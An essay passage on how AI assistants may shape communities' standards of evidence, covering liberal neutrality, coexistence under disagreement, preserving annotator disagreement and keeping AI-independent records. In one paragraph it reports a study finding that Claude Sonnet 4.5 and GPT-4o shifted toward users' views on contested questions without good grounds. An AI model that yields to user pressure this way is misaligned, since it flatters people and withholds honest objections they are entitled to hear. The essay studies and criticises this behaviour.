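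Outsiders might also impose a policy, for example by requiring every assistant to tell children about evolution. Liberals can object to this without thinking that all standards are equally good. Those in Rawls's tradition hold that a state should justify its political principles by public reasons, which citizens with different outlooks could accept. The philosopher Elizabeth Edenberg argues that these liberals should take no position on how disagreement between peers affects the justification of people's beliefs. Such a state can protect Henry's freedom to raise his children in his faith without deciding whether meeting Richard should have made him less confident in it. A more practical objection is that whoever gains the power to correct other people's standards may have worse ones, and the conquerors who gave the town an oracle probably thought they were improving it.

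An interventionist can answer that leaving a community alone is also a choice about who shapes its standards. If the elders control a child's teacher, novels and AI assistant, she isn't forming her views freely. People outside her village also have a stake if it refuses vaccines or empties a shared water supply. And a community whose standards have already changed won't ask for help, so outsiders who wait to be invited may never act.

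These arguments are strong where children or neighbours are harmed, and much weaker for adults who hold a harmless belief about the distant past. They also support a law that lets every sixteen-year-old talk in private to a teacher from outside better than one that fixes what they must conclude, because it interferes less. The elders would still call the first law an attack, and from their point of view they would have a case. Lynch's game suggests that an interventionist could ask whether she would accept the same law if people whose standards she despised were in power and her own children were the sixteen-year-olds. She might accept a right to a private conversation, but probably not a power to retrain everyone's assistant.

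Leibo and colleagues would rather ask how people can live together than how to bring them to agreement. In their view, societies work despite conflicts that argument can't settle, because they have ways of resolving the disputes that result. Leibo and colleagues reject the idea that society has some deep shared objective and that disagreements are misunderstandings that enough discussion would clear up. They suspect that aiming for alignment may do more harm than good, since it may inevitably mean that one group imposes its values on others.

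The village and the geologist's university could coexist on these terms. They can trade, share a road and take their quarrels to the same court without agreeing on the age of the valley. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls some such arrangements "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people settle something important while leaving much else open. For example, both sides might agree that schools should teach scientific and religious perspectives, and work out the details as they go. The risk is that one side gets to appoint the people who interpret the agreement.

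Coexistence becomes harder when a dispute depends on a fact. If neighbours claim that the village's wells are draining their land, the court has to decide what counts as evidence, which raises Kappel's problem again. It might be able to use a narrow rule, such as measuring the water on the first of each month with a rope that both sides have inspected. The parties could then know when somebody had to stop pumping, even if they never agreed on why the water was falling.

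Leibo and colleagues also want AI systems to behave appropriately in as many settings as possible, because a comedy writer and a kindergarten need different things. This makes sense for humor, but an assistant that also adopted each community's rules of evidence would answer questions about the past from scripture in a village and from geology at a university. That would keep the peace between the two communities, but a curious child in either one would have one less way to learn that the other view existed. Agreed rules also only help communities that still differ. If one set of standards had spread everywhere, there would be no conflict to manage and nobody with different standards left to ask for terms.

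### Acting while people still disagree

All of these appeals work better while a community's standards are still open to outside challenge. One early measure is to build assistants that show why they change their answers. Suppose Ana's assistant tells her that a mushroom is poisonous, she insists that it isn't, and the assistant changes its answer. It should show whether it did so because she described the gills in more detail or only because she was annoyed, so that she can judge whether the reason was a good one.

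In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) want assistants to revise their positions in response to new evidence, an argument or a neglected value, but not in response to pressure. They call this "repair". They also want assistants to mark the limits of any view they express and to bring conflicts between values into the open. They worry that a model can represent every opinion on average while no user meets more than one. If 500 people favour a policy, 500 oppose it, and the assistant agrees with each of them, its answers are balanced overall but nobody has heard an objection.

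In a small test with questions about contested values, Vishwarupe and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 (198 cases) and GPT-4o (100 cases) both tended to move towards the user's view while giving poor grounds for doing so. They connect this with training on people's ratings of single answers. When a user is displeased, giving in usually earns the best rating. Newer models have since replaced both of these, and the test measured what the models did, not whether users reasoned better when an assistant gave its reasons. The test also needs a standard for what makes a revision "principled". Vishwarupe and colleagues take seriously the question of whose standard that should be, but scoring the revisions still requires choosing one.

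Developers can also stop discarding disagreement when they build a system. They often ask several people to label each example and keep only the majority's answer. Suppose 60% of people think a survey outweighs a personal story and 40% think the reverse. If developers take a majority vote among 101 randomly chosen people on each example, about 98% of the labels will follow the larger group. A model trained on those labels would learn near-unanimous agreement from a population split 60 to 40.

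Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, call the unjustified loss of such differences "perspectival homogenization". It can happen while a single system is being developed, even if every other system is quite different. They point to models that too often labelled posts in African American English as toxic, or failed to recognise homophobic posts as hate speech. They want developers to consider disagreement when choosing whom to consult, deciding how those people will communicate, and reporting the results. One suggestion is to collect people's justifications as well as their verdicts. This matters especially for standards of reasoning, because two people can give the same label for reasons that would lead them to label the next example differently.

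There is better evidence for this measure than for the others. Fazelpour and Fleisher cite studies in which developers who included more perspectives, or went beyond majority voting, built more accurate and robust models. They also propose a framework for deciding when disagreement is worth keeping, and say that not all of it is. Nobody has tested whether preserving disagreement in a model's training preserves it among the people who use the model. Preserving the disagreement in labels would also do little good if the people supplying them had all asked the same assistant first.

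The remaining measure is to keep some communities and records that do not depend on any one AI system. No experiment supports it, and the case for it rests mostly on arguments about what outsiders need. Peirce's doubters needed to compare themselves with people in other countries. People in the crises MacIntyre describes need to know how they came to believe what they do, and they may need another tradition to borrow from. Libraries help with this, but few old books record how an ordinary farmer weighed the results of a trial against a confident adviser's advice.

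A town could record that fairly cheaply. Each spring it might give 200 randomly chosen residents a short case in which a careful trial and a confident expert disagree. Without using an AI assistant, they would judge the case and write down their reasons. If 70% sided with the trial in one year and 60% did ten years later, the fall would be just large enough to be statistically significant. The townspeople might decide that residents used to trust trials too much, and they might be right. To keep the comparison trustworthy, the town would need to store the answers on paper and keep a few people who still know how to run a trial.
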